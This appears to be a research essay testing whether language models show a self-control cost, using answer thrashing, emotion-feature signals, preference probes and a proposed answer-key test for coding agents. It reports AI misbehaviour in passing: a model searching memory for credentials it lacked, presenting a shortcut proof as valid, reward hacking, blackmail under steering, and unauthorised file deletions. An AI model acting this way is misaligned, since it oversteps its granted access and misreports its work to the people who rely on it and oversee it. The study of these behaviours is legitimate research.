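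Another possibility is that the model chose 48 deliberately. A student who remembers that the answer key has 48 has some reason to doubt her own answer of 24, and a student who only wants marks has a reason to write 48 even if she is sure the key is wrong. Either reason could explain why the model submitted 48, but not why it complained about writing it by accident, unless the complaints are just the kind of text people write when they keep making a mistake.

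Part of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula does fit. The dieter picks the option with the highest u + v, and Opus 4.6 also combined two influences. Suppose that its calculation adds 3 points to the score for 24 and its memory adds 4 to the score for 48. Language models usually make each option's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Since 48 leads by 1 point, the model writes it about 73 percent of the time and 24 otherwise, so it will seem to keep changing its mind.

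But any system whose output depends on two influences fits a sum like this one, including a person in January who knows the new year but is used to writing the old one. The formula becomes a theory of self-control when it subtracts the highest temptation utility on the menu, which implies that having 48 available makes the model worse off even when it answers 24. The model's switching between the two numbers is not evidence that it is worse off when 48 is available.

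### Would the model prefer a menu without 48?

Opus 4.6 always had the full menu, so its episodes can't show how it ranks menus. A restricted menu would be easy to build, because the software that runs a language model can set the probability of any word to zero. Researchers could give the model a tool that blocks "48" for the rest of its answer, and using the tool would use up some of its remaining steps.

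Researchers would have to offer the tool at the right time. Before the first slip, the model has no reason to expect one, and a chooser who doesn't foresee a temptation won't give anything up to avoid it. After three or four slips, the model's own text contains evidence that it may slip again, since a sentence like "I keep writing 48" is already a rough forecast.

A thrashing model might well accept the offer to have 48 blocked, but that would only show a preference for commitment, not a self-control cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the model and a wrong one 0, and it expects to submit 48 with 73 percent probability. The full menu is then worth 0.27 and the restricted one 1. Even with no self-control cost, the model should give up as much as 0.73 to have 48 blocked, because it expects to make a mistake.

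If the model were certain to recover in the end, its willingness to give something up to avoid thrashing would be more informative, because fear of a wrong answer could no longer explain it. Even then, the model might only want to save the many steps that thrashing uses.

When Mythos Preview couldn't output the right answer, it occasionally gave up and submitted a null answer, such as an empty list. If this was a choice, the model ranked no answer above the wrong one, which would support the assumption that its commitment utility for the wrong answer is low. But the null answer may just have been the easiest way to end the response.

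### Do the recoveries count as resistance?

Under the formula, Opus 4.6 incurred no self-control cost when it submitted 48, because it chose the most tempting option, like the dieter who eats the burger. Thrashing can involve a self-control cost only in episodes where the model ends up with the right answer.

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview recovered in most cases and gave the right output in the text meant for the user. This may not be evidence of resistance, because recovery could also happen by chance. If each attempt has a 73 percent chance of producing the wrong answer, ten independent attempts have a 96 percent chance of producing the right one at least once. The model only has to keep trying and stop when it recognizes the right answer. In practice, the attempts may not be independent, since each "48" already in the text may make the next one more likely.

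The checking is still a form of control, since the model compares what it wrote with what it worked out and keeps going if the two don't match. People do the same when they proofread, which can be tiring without involving any temptation. In Toussaert's experiment, by contrast, almost none of the people who had asked for the restricted menu opened the story.

On some problems with wrong labels, the feature for the wrong answer was probably active, but the model wrote the right answer the first time. Nobody would call these episodes thrashing, but they are the ones that correspond to successful self-control. If resisting has a cost, it should show up in them. Anthropic's averages of emotion signals leave them out, because they cover only episodes in which the model slipped.

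### Could the emotion signals be the cost?

In Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. A feature for apologizing for one's own mistakes, usually slips of the tongue or typos, was active in many episodes, and a feature for frustration was active in some. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the activations over 40 episodes and compared them with directions it had matched to emotion concepts. Activity along the directions for negative emotions, especially "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity for positive emotions, such as "calm" and "content", fell at the first wrong answer and rose again when the model recovered.

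Something in the model changes during these episodes, consistently enough to still show up after averaging. But the same kinds of signal also appear when the model isn't being pulled towards an answer it has found to be wrong.

| Episode | Pull towards a known wrong answer? | Sign of distress |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 writes 48 instead of 24 | Yes | Panic and self-criticism features, typical of thrashing |
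| Opus 4.6 gets stuck on an integral | No | Frustration feature |
| Mythos Preview tries a broken tool 847 times | No | Signals for "frustrated", then "desperate" |
| Opus 5 hesitates between 1/3 and 2/5 | No, it could defend both | Text graded 5 out of 5 for distress |

In the last case, from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, the model changed its mind 30 times about a probability problem before settling on an answer. A model can therefore go back and forth in a very similar style, with cries of frustration, when it is simply unsure, whereas in the 24 and 48 episode the arithmetic was conclusive.

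The panic feature is particularly unspecific. Anthropic reports that it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress, and estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. If Opus 4.6 thrashed in about one transcript in 3,000, the feature was active roughly 15 times as often as the model thrashed, so at most about 7 percent of those episodes could have involved thrashing. The two rates come from different reports and may not count episodes the same way, but the gap is large.

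The timing also fits badly with a self-control cost, which should appear when the model passes up the wrong answer and disappear when it gives in. The signals in Mythos Preview rose when the model wrote the wrong answer and fell when it wrote the right one, which looks more like a reaction to making a mistake. But the pull may have been strongest during the thrashing and faded by the time the model recovered. Averages can't rule that out, because nobody measured the strength of the pull alongside the emotion signals.

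The direction for outrage stands for a concept and may be active because the text has an outraged tone, so its signal does not show that anything is outraged. The readings also depend on the setting. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mythos 5's readings showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when a question opened with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team.

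In later models, Anthropic tracked a broader pattern of wavering between answers, and it reported in September 2026 that responses with high uncertainty and repeated changes of answer were three to five times as likely to express distress. For Mythos 5.1, it attributes only about 1 percent of the distress in training to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were difficult or hard to check. A problem with a wrong label would presumably count as broken, so wrong labels can't explain much of the distress in that model.

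### The model's own description

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances (separate runs) of the model about its preferences and possible moral status. The model considered thrashing an unusually plausible source of negative experience, if it has experiences at all. One instance described thrashing as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", and said we should expect suffering where what a system computes conflicts with what it is compelled to do.

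The interview is weak evidence about what happens during thrashing. The instance in the interview was not the one that had thrashed, and models don't normally remember their training episodes, so it was probably interpreting a description. Two of the three instances had read drafts of Anthropic's report, its published constitution or both, which may have shaped their answers. Training also affects how models talk about themselves. When Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's cautious remarks about its own experience back to the training data, it often found examples written to shape the model's character. Anthropic thinks the model probably has no reliable way to observe its own states.

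Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its own reports, and the model repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against its internal states.

Even taken at face value, Opus 4.6's account describes compulsion. A person who can't act on what she knows to be right has no choice to make, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter could eat the salad but would incur a self-control cost. The model's complaints in the triangle episode also suggest compulsion, since they are about accidents and possession, and it never wrote that it wanted to answer 48.

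### Separating the pull from the mistakes

Anthropic came close to testing this by accident when it developed safeguards that altered Mythos 5's capabilities while it was running, to stop people from using the model to build competing systems. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress that resembled answer thrashing. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model. The prototypes show that interfering with a model's reasoning can produce signs of distress. They also suggest that failure alone can do this, because Anthropic mentions no particular wrong answer that drew the model in.

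The simplest intervention on thrashing, suppressing the feature for "48", would remove both the pull toward that answer and the mistake of giving it. If the emotion signals then went down, either change could be the cause. To tell which, researchers need to change each while keeping the other the same.

Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same problems, giving one copy wrong labels on a random selection of them. Only that copy should be pulled toward the wrong answers on those problems. Researchers can also control which answer appears by inserting 24 or 48 into the model's text where it states its result, and then measure the emotion signals just after that point.

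| Copy of the model | Answer that appears | Signals if the pull causes them | Signals if mistakes cause them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the wrong label | 48 | High | High |
| Trained on the wrong label | 24 | High | Low |
| Trained on the right label | 48 | Low | High |
| Trained on the right label | 24 | Low | Low |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. If the signals are high when the first copy's text contains only the right answer, the pull causes them without any visible mistake. Strengthening or weakening the feature in steps should then change the signals in steps too.

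A self-control cost should also depend on which options are available. If the researchers block "48" and tell the model, the most tempting option is gone and the cost should disappear, even if the feature for "48" stays active. If the signals stay high after that, they come from a conflict inside the model that removing the option doesn't relieve, and the model would have no reason to give anything up for a restricted menu.

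## Internal signals that predict and change a model's choices

Anthropic recorded emotion signals during answer thrashing, but nobody measured how strongly the model was drawn to the wrong answer. Gilg and colleagues came closer to such a measurement for choices between tasks. They used the activations of two open-weight models to predict which tasks the models would choose, and in one of the two they could reverse the choice by changing the activations. This is good evidence that something inside a model represents how appealing an option is. But a self-control cost is a difference between two temptation utilities, and neither can be worked out from a signal for overall appeal.

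### Predicting a choice from activations

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real user requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, in random order, and had each model choose which one to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility to each task, as in the paired-choice tests.

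They then gave the model each task alone and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict each task's utility. The weights form a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector. On tasks left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left out a whole topic and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

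A probe can predict preferences without standing for them, so Gilg and colleagues set three tests for what they call an evaluative representation, one that stands for how favourable an option is to the model in its current context:

- It predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
- Its response to a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes.
- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

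Gemma's preference vector passed all three. Qwen's passed the first, passed the second less clearly, and failed the third.

### Does the probe only read the task?

If a model likes mathematics, a probe could predict its choices by recognising mathematics. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers representing its content. This probe predicted both models' choices less well, and the gap widened on topics left out of the training.

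Keeping the task the same and changing the preference is a more convincing test. When the prompt included a line such as "You adore cheese", the models chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose correspondingly (r = 0.95). Another test changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. Out of 50 tasks, the probe ranked the task on that subject first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

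Gilg and colleagues found that a persona prompt could reverse which replies the probe scored higher. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and inserted answers that fulfilled the requests, so that the model processed them as its own replies. With Gemma's default persona, the probe scored the harmless replies 4.52 points higher. With a prompt describing a cruel character who takes pleasure in suffering, it scored the harmful replies 1.15 points higher. The encoder still scored the harmless replies higher, though the gap fell from 3.23 points to 1.01, so the words of the conversation alone don't easily explain the reversal.

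This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the end of the inserted reply. In Qwen, and in both models at the end of the request, the gap shrank without changing sign. The encoder is also not purely descriptive, because its probe learned from the same utilities and reversed its scores for true and false statements when a prompt ordered the model to lie. Together, these results make it unlikely that the probe reads only the task, but the evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen.

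### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. At the strongest setting, the change was 6 percent of the activations' average size. The probability that Gemma chose the task with the added vector was about 99 percent, compared with about 1 percent when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering also worked under the cruel persona, where it could make Gemma choose a harmless task against the character's stated tastes.

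Gilg and colleagues settled on the 6 percent limit after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on them. The effect's failure to carry over to Qwen is a bigger concern. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, Qwen's choices shifted by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better. Much stronger steering didn't help. Gilg and colleagues suspect the cause is Qwen's architecture, in which different parts of the network process different words.

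Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that changed behaviour most.

The direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose that one activation equals the concept plus some noise, and that a second activation contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept. But steering along the probe's direction also changes the second activation, which the concept does not affect. The best steering direction would change only the first.

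A model may therefore represent preferences even if attempts to steer it fail. And when steering along a direction does change a model's choices, the model may not normally rely on that direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 percent of its choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed as many as a quarter of them. Gemma apparently has other ways to arrive at the same choice. Similarly, if steering along a temptation direction made a model give in, the model's ordinary temptations might still not depend on that direction.

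### Why choices reveal only the sum

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not measure a self-control cost, because choices from a menu depend only on u + v. The other term in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the highest v on the menu, is the same whichever option the chooser takes, so it can't affect her choice. Her choices therefore reveal each option's u + v, but not how much of it comes from u and how much from v.

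The dieter from the lunch example has a double whose choices are identical. This second person simply likes burgers best and feels no temptation.

| | Salad | Fish | Burger | Value of salad and burger | Value of salad alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter: u, v | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Burger lover: u, v | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Both: u + v | 4 | 3 | 5 | | |

A paired-choice test can recover only the bottom row, so a probe trained on either person's choices would have the same three numbers as its target. Yet the dieter would give up three units to have the burger removed, while the burger lover would be one unit worse off without it. The same problem arises for any set of utilities, because moving some amount from v to u for any option leaves every sum unchanged.

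The probe might still happen to read u. If few of the 6,000 tasks tempted the model, u and u + v would be almost the same, and a direction for u would predict choices very well. But nothing in the choices could reveal this.

In one experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave models conflicting tastes, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, and then offered them a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score closely followed changes in behaviour (r = 0.88). This helps to establish that the probe tracks preference, since the prompt didn't say which taste should outweigh the other. But the score was a net result of the two tastes, so a chooser torn between them would get the same score as one who was mildly interested in the problem.

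Adding a second probe would not by itself solve this, because paired choices fix utilities only up to an arbitrary unit and zero point. Researchers could ask the model which single task it would rather be limited to, fit utilities to those answers, train a probe on them to read u, and subtract its output from the first probe's to get v. But the first fit could return 8, 6 and 10 for salad, fish and burger instead of 4, 3 and 5, since both sets describe the same choices equally well. Subtracting the dieter's u of 4, 2 and 1 would then give 4, 4 and 9, making salad look as tempting as fish, although its true temptation utility is lower. To put the two scales in the same unit, researchers need choices between menus, such as the lottery comparisons that measured how much the burger tempted the dieter.

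### Emotion signals for tasks a model prefers

Emotion signals don't come from choices, so they might not have this problem. Anthropic's 2026 research on emotion concepts, reviewed in Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), started with short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers averaged Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it processed the stories, then subtracted the average for the other emotions to get a direction for that emotion. The main axis along which the 171 directions differ had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

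Steering the model along the "desperate" direction also made it more likely to use blackmail in a test and to reward hack, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task. Steering towards "loving" made it more sycophantic. But the researchers found no separate directions for the assistant's own emotions. The model used the same ones for the assistant, the user and characters in a story.

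Anthropic compared signals of this kind with the task preferences of four models. It had each model choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks, ranked the tasks, and measured the signals just before the model began replying to each task. The table lists the signals that correlated most strongly with the ranking.

| Model | Higher for preferred tasks | Lower for preferred tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Surprised (+0.42) | Indifferent (−0.61) |
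| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ecstatic (+0.62) | Compassionate (−0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Surprised, enraged (+0.44 each) | Self-conscious (−0.61) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Awestruck (+0.50) | Indifferent (−0.61) |

The models' task preferences correlated more strongly with arousal, meaning how intense an emotion is, than with pleasantness. Across the four models, the correlation with arousal was between 0.35 and 0.43, while the correlation with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic interprets this as heightened engagement, probably because many preferred tasks are hard or involve people in difficulty.

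Opus 4.6's "enraged" signal tends to be stronger on the tasks the model likes best, which is a problem for treating negative emotion signals as a cost. Williams makes a broader objection. The existing experiments show that these internal states influence behaviour, but they don't distinguish a state that is good or bad for the model from a preference, a judgement about value, or role-play.

The signals may also reflect the prompt. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which tasks were most helpful instead of which it preferred, the two rankings correlated at only 0.48, and the signal most closely associated with the helpful tasks was "desperate". This is probably because help matters most to people in trouble, so the signal reflected the user's situation. Gilg and colleagues kept the task fixed to address this objection, but Anthropic's correlations compare different tasks, so the objection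 still applies to them.

### What a self-control cost would need inside a model

On a literal reading, the terms of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula have to correspond to something in the activations. That requires four things:

- The model has two separable values for each option, one for how good it is to be limited to that option and one for how strongly the option pulls.
- The pull of an option that the model passes up persists after the choice, while the model does something else.
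- Something gets worse for the model as that pull grows, even though the choice stays the same.
- This cost affects which menu the model chooses later.

A system could meet only some of these conditions. As far as anyone knows, the pigeons and the program with 1,000 learners would meet none of the first three, although both learned to choose the restricted menu.

### Two values for one option

Gilg and colleagues found more than one direction that predicts preferences, but these are probably not separate representations of u and v. They removed the preference vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Each new probe predicted choices almost as well on familiar kinds of tasks. On topics left out of the training, predictions became much worse once the first direction was removed, so the later directions seem to capture quirks of particular topics.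 All the probes were also trained on the same sums of u and v, and nothing in that training would have led any of them to isolate temptation.

Mythos Preview's two rankings are better evidence. The model ranked the same tasks differently by preference than by helpfulness, and it reasoned about both when choosing between designing a low-cost water filter and an immersive artwork about an animal's senses. It acknowledged that the filter was more useful but picked the artwork as more captivating. A person who said this might be describing temptation, but the model may equally have cared more about interesting work than about usefulness, without regret. In that case, both considerations belong in u.

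Anthropic also found two opposing influences on a single action. An early version of Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials, so it began searching the computer's memory for them. During the search, features for security risk and for persisting after failure were both active. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model mostly stopped searching. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risk.

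This is roughly what a conflict between u and v would look like inside the model. But a feature for risky code responds to one kind of situation, whereas a utility has to place every option on the same scale. Researchers could look for such a scale by training one probe on choices between single tasks that the model would then have to do, and another on free choices. They would also need to use menu choices to match the units.

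### A pull that outlasts the choice

In Toussaert's experiment, people could open the secret story with one click at any point during the 45 minutes, so those who resisted it had to keep resisting. A language model that has picked one task still has the text of the other in its prompt, but any temptation may be gone.

Gilg and colleagues tested where Gemma stores its choice. They presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other, which reversed the model's choice in 57 percent of cases. Copying a single layer worked for a band of layers in the middle of the network but not for the layers after it, apparently because later layers had already received the decision by then. In a smaller set of prompts where copying reversed 84 percent of choices, it still reversed 31 percent after the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated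 ones. The signal passed from the prompt to the reply is therefore partly an instruction to pick a position, such as the first task, and that part carries no information about how good either task is.

A pull could still linger, because a language model stores intermediate results for each word it processes and can use them again whenever it writes a new word. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) showed that these stored results can carry a good or bad state forward without any sign of it in the text.

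In one experiment, researchers had each of seven models write passages, without steering, about its present experience in two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then ran the finished text through the model again and steered it towards pleasant or unpleasant emotions only during the passages about one zone. With steering off, they asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so only the stored results of processing it could differ. In five of the seven models, the choice shifted towards the zone with pleasant steering and away from the one with unpleasant steering. Stronger steering produced larger shifts, and steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

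So a language model can retain an influence that doesn't show in its text but later affects its choice. In this experiment, however, the model didn't reject any option, and the researchers, not a tempting option, produced the state. To test whether a rejected option continues to tempt a model, researchers could have the model work on the same chosen task in every run and vary only the rejected task, making it dull in some runs and appealing in others. If the preference vector or an emotion signal differed during the work, the rejected task would still be affecting the model.

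### A cost that grows while the choice stays the same

The signal that comes closest to a self-control cost is the "desperate" signal Anthropic tracked while Mythos Preview tried to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved as stated. The model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified but made an honest attempt. The signal rose as its attempts failed and stayed high while it said it was giving up and then kept trying. The signal dropped when the model settled on a trivial special case, with the free variables set to zero, and rose again when the model briefly doubted that this shortcut would work. The model confidently presented a final proof that was wrong. Anthropic reports that similar signals rose before reward hacking in some other cases.

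The timing of this signal fits a self-control cost better than the timing of the signals in answer thrashing did. Under the formula, the cost is positive while the model resists a shortcut and zero once it takes it. This signal was high while the model resisted and fell when it took the shortcut. But failure could produce the same pattern if repeated failure raises the signal and any promising way out, honest or not, lowers it. The signal also rose over the 847 attempts with a broken tool, when there was no shortcut to resist.

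Under the formula, a higher cost of resisting a shortcut makes giving in more likely, other things being equal. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" did make it more likely to take shortcuts, as expected if the signal reflected such a cost. But steering would have the same effect if it only made any way out look better to the model, which would raise the shortcut's commitment utility and leave the cost of resisting it unchanged.

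Other emotion signals had the opposite effect. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions that users had not authorised, such as deleting files. Steering towards frustration made it deliberate more and do less damage. Negative signals therefore don't always mean that a model is about to give in.

Because a self-control cost has to rise while the choice stays the same, the obvious test is to strengthen the unchosen option without changing the choice. Gilg and colleagues' method allows this in part. When Gemma chose between two harmless tasks, adding the preference vector to only one of them barely raised its chance of choosing that task. Researchers could therefore steer toward the rejected task, keep the many runs in which Gemma still picked the other one, and check whether Gemma's work got worse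 or its emotion signals changed as the steering increased.

The result would be hard to interpret without a separate measure of v, though. Steering along the preference vector raises the sum, but the increase could be entirely in u. The formula would then predict no change in the cost, because the rejected option would be better but no more tempting. Finding no change could therefore mean either that the model has no self-control cost or that the steering did not affect it.

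### An effect on later menu choices

The fourth condition connects the internal evidence to behaviour. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher and one of Gilg's co-authors, sets a similar requirement for valenced experiences, which feel good or bad. In his slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he proposes that a state that evaluates something as bad has to motivate an action, such as stopping it or avoiding it in future. He contrasts this with programs that calculate a value for each possible action and take the action with the highest value. Because these values end the calculation rather than feed into further thought, he considers them more like feelings of motivation. The same doubt applies to the preference vector, which may only reflect which option the model is inclined to choose.

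Berg and Kaiser let OLMo-2-32B, an open-weight model, remove the steering. They first applied an "adjustment" without explaining what it did, had the model write under its influence, and then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. The model cleared strongly negative steering on about 35 percent of turns, half-strength negative steering on about 21 percent, random directions on about 7 percent, and positive steering on 4 to 5 percent. It showed little tendency to give itself positive steering. In one conversation, it cleared a negative adjustment and denied having personal experiences in the same turn.

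This is the best evidence that a model will act to get rid of a negative internal state. But the model could see the text it had written under steering, so it may have been correcting gloomy or faulty writing. The model also gave up nothing by clearing the adjustment, although Berg and Kaiser cite an experiment in which a model could remove a pain-related direction only by doing worse on its task.

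Their experiment with the zones raises a different doubt. Steering the model on passages about visits by a person called Maya changed its own choice about as much as steering it on passages about its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The state seems to have become a good or bad quality of the zone for any visitor. This doesn't show that the model lacks a state of its own, since a person may also avoid a restaurant because a friend had a bad time there. But a self-control cost falls on the one who resists, so a model that avoided a menu for that reason should give more weight to its own strain than to Maya's.

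OLMo also had the same options after it cleared the steering, so it had removed an adjustment rather than an option. To meet the fourth condition, the negative state would have to arise when the model turned down a tempting option, and the model would then have to give something up for a menu without that option. Researchers could also weaken the state directly. If the model then stopped giving something up for the restricted menu, but still resisted the option whenever it was available, the state would function as the self-control cost in the formula.

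## A menu test for an AI agent, worked through with numbers

No published experiment seems to have let an AI system give something up to have a tempting option removed from its own menu, though one may have gone unnoticed in the long reports that developers publish with their models. In the closest published work, the systems either bound themselves to influence another player or faced a temptation they could not remove. Such a test would not be hard to build, and an example with made-up numbers shows what it could establish and how it could mislead.

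### Contracts between agents

Language model agents restrict their own actions in some games. *CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark of social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. In one part, each agent drafts a contract that commits players to share some of what they gain from another's cooperation, and the agents vote on which draft to adopt. The agents in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) negotiate their own contracts in a bargaining task.

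An agent may sign a contract that restricts its menu because of what the other player will then do, even if nothing on the menu tempts it. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without a contract both end up with 1. Either would give up as much as 2 for a contract that stops both from defecting.

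Yan, Jiang and colleagues studied commitment devices for language model agents in *Get It Cooperating*. According to *FRP-38*, a post on the project, GPT-4 agents in an apple-harvesting game sometimes agreed not to pick the apples near them, then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. This looks like Dean's example of a person who signs a contract that fines her for eating the burger. But the post attributes the agreements to GPT-4's cooperative tendencies, and a contract in a shared orchard also affects the other players.

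A larger menu made models behave worse in a gambling experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that models took more risks when they could choose the size of their bets, even when the largest allowed bet was the same. A model that foresaw this might prefer a fixed bet, but the researchers assigned the menus and did not ask the models which one they would rather have.

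### Waiting for a marshmallow

The closest published work on self-control is *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026). It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat now or a better reward if they waited. An agent had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow" every minute for 20 minutes. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, and waiting until the end earned 2.

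All the agents ran on one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 19,200 runs, 12.5 percent of agents ate at the first opportunity and 75.9 percent waited until the end. Agents that could see what others were doing were somewhat more likely to eat. Agents that had to question themselves before each decision were also somewhat more likely to eat than agents that could choose whether to do so.

Most of the temptation came from the prompt. Manakina and colleagues gave the agents personas with an age and a level of desire for sweets. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and about 30 times as high for a persona that craved sweets as for a neutral one. When they removed both traits, nearly every agent waited. The agents that ate may therefore have been acting out the personas they were given.

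The agents that waited don't reveal a menu preference either. Suppose that waiting has a commitment utility of 2 and eating has 1. One agent feels no temptation, while another has a temptation utility of 0.5 for eating and 0 for waiting. The second agent's combined utility is 2 for waiting and 1.5 for eating, so both agents wait for all 20 minutes and collect the same 2 points. But the second agent values its situation at only 1.5, because resisting the marshmallow has a self-control cost of 0.5. An offer to remove the marshmallow at the start in return for a final reward of 1.8 would distinguish the two, since the second agent would accept and the first would refuse, but the benchmark includes no such offer.

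### An answer key within reach

Suppose a coding agent must write a program that passes a set of tests. The user wants the program written from scratch, but the agent's working folder contains a file with a finished solution. Before starting, the agent can have this answer key locked away for the whole task or leave it where it is.

Suppose that solving the task honestly has a commitment utility u of 10 and a temptation utility v of 0, and that copying the key has 4 and 3. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula then gives these values:

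| Menu | What the agent does | Self-control cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve only (key locked) | Solves | 0 | 10 |
| Solve or copy | Solves | 3 | 7 |
| Copy only | Copies | 0 | 4 |

With both options available, u + v is 10 for solving and 7 for copying, so the agent solves the task honestly. It still has a self-control cost of 3, which reduces the menu's value to 7, so it would give up as much as 3 units to lock the key. An agent with the same commitment utilities and no temptation would value the full menu at 10 and give up nothing to lock the key.

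The agent has to give up something it can use in exchange for the lock. Taking steps from the task itself would make copying more attractive, so they could come from a second, unrelated task that follows and has no key. If the agent has 100 steps for that task and values every ten at one unit, it should give up as many as 30 for the lock. Researchers can find the limit by asking for a different number of steps in each run and seeing where the agent switches from accepting to refusing. They can find the other two gaps in the table the same way. For example, the agent should give up as many as 60 steps to get the solve-only menu instead of the copy-only one.

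As in Toussaert's experiment, the software should sometimes override the agent's request, so that some agents that asked for the lock have to work with the key in reach. The agent also has to choose its menu and do the task in the same run under the same instructions. A persona changed the odds of eating a marshmallow 66-fold, so a menu choice under one persona is weak evidence about temptation under another.

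The task has to be hard enough that the key would help. Agents often pick tools with more access to a system than they need, and they do so more often after another tool has failed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) measures this risk. An agent that solves every problem at the first attempt may never be tempted, so its honesty would show little about whether it can resist temptation.

### An agent that copies half the time

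A second agent might feel no pull from the key while solving the task but copy in half of its runs, which is random indulgence. The full menu gives it 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. It ranks the three menus exactly as the first agent does and would give up the same 3 units for the lock. Further questions about which menus it prefers won't distinguish the two agents.

The two agents differ in how often they copy, which the overridden runs measure. If the agent never copies in 100 such runs, its true rate of copying is unlikely to be above 3 percent, because an agent that copied 3 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of 100 honest runs in a row. Each lapse loses 6 units, so a risk of up to 3 percent accounts for at most 0.18 of the 3 units and leaves at least 2.82 unexplained. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs.

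| Runs without any copying | Highest plausible rate of copying | Most that lapses can explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.55 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.02 |

Random indulgence is a more serious rival explanation for a language model's behavior than for a person's. The software that runs a model usually picks each word at random, using the probabilities the model assigns, so the same agent, with the same preferences, can solve a task honestly in one run and copy in the next. The risk grows with the length of the task. An agent with a 1 percent chance of opening the key at each step will open it within 69 steps in about half of all runs. If the agent knew this, locking the key would be an ordinary precaution against accidents.

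The 0.18 also depends on how bad copying is for the agent. Developers train models not to cheat, so copying might have a commitment utility of −90 instead of 4. A lapse would then lose 100 units, and a 3 percent risk of one would account for the whole price of 3. Researchers would need about 1,000 honest runs to reduce the part of the price that this risk could explain to 0.3.

They could also measure directly how much the agent would give up to avoid a lapse. Suppose the key is already locked, but in 3 percent of runs the software replaces the agent's work with the copied solution, and the agent can give up steps to prevent this. The agent with a utility of 4 for copying should offer 0.18 units, and the one with −90 should offer 3. An agent that offers 0.18 here and 3 for the lock isn't giving up steps for the lock mainly to avoid lapses. This comparison is imperfect because an agent might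 mind its own copying more than copying by the software.

### What the agent expects of itself

Even 1,000 honest runs don't settle whether the agent has a self-control cost, because the amount it gives up for the lock depends on what it expected when it chose its menu. An agent that wrongly believes it will copy half the time would give up 3 units for the lock and then never copy, leaving the same record as an agent with a self-control cost. So researchers also need the agent's forecast of how often it will copy, recorded before the task.

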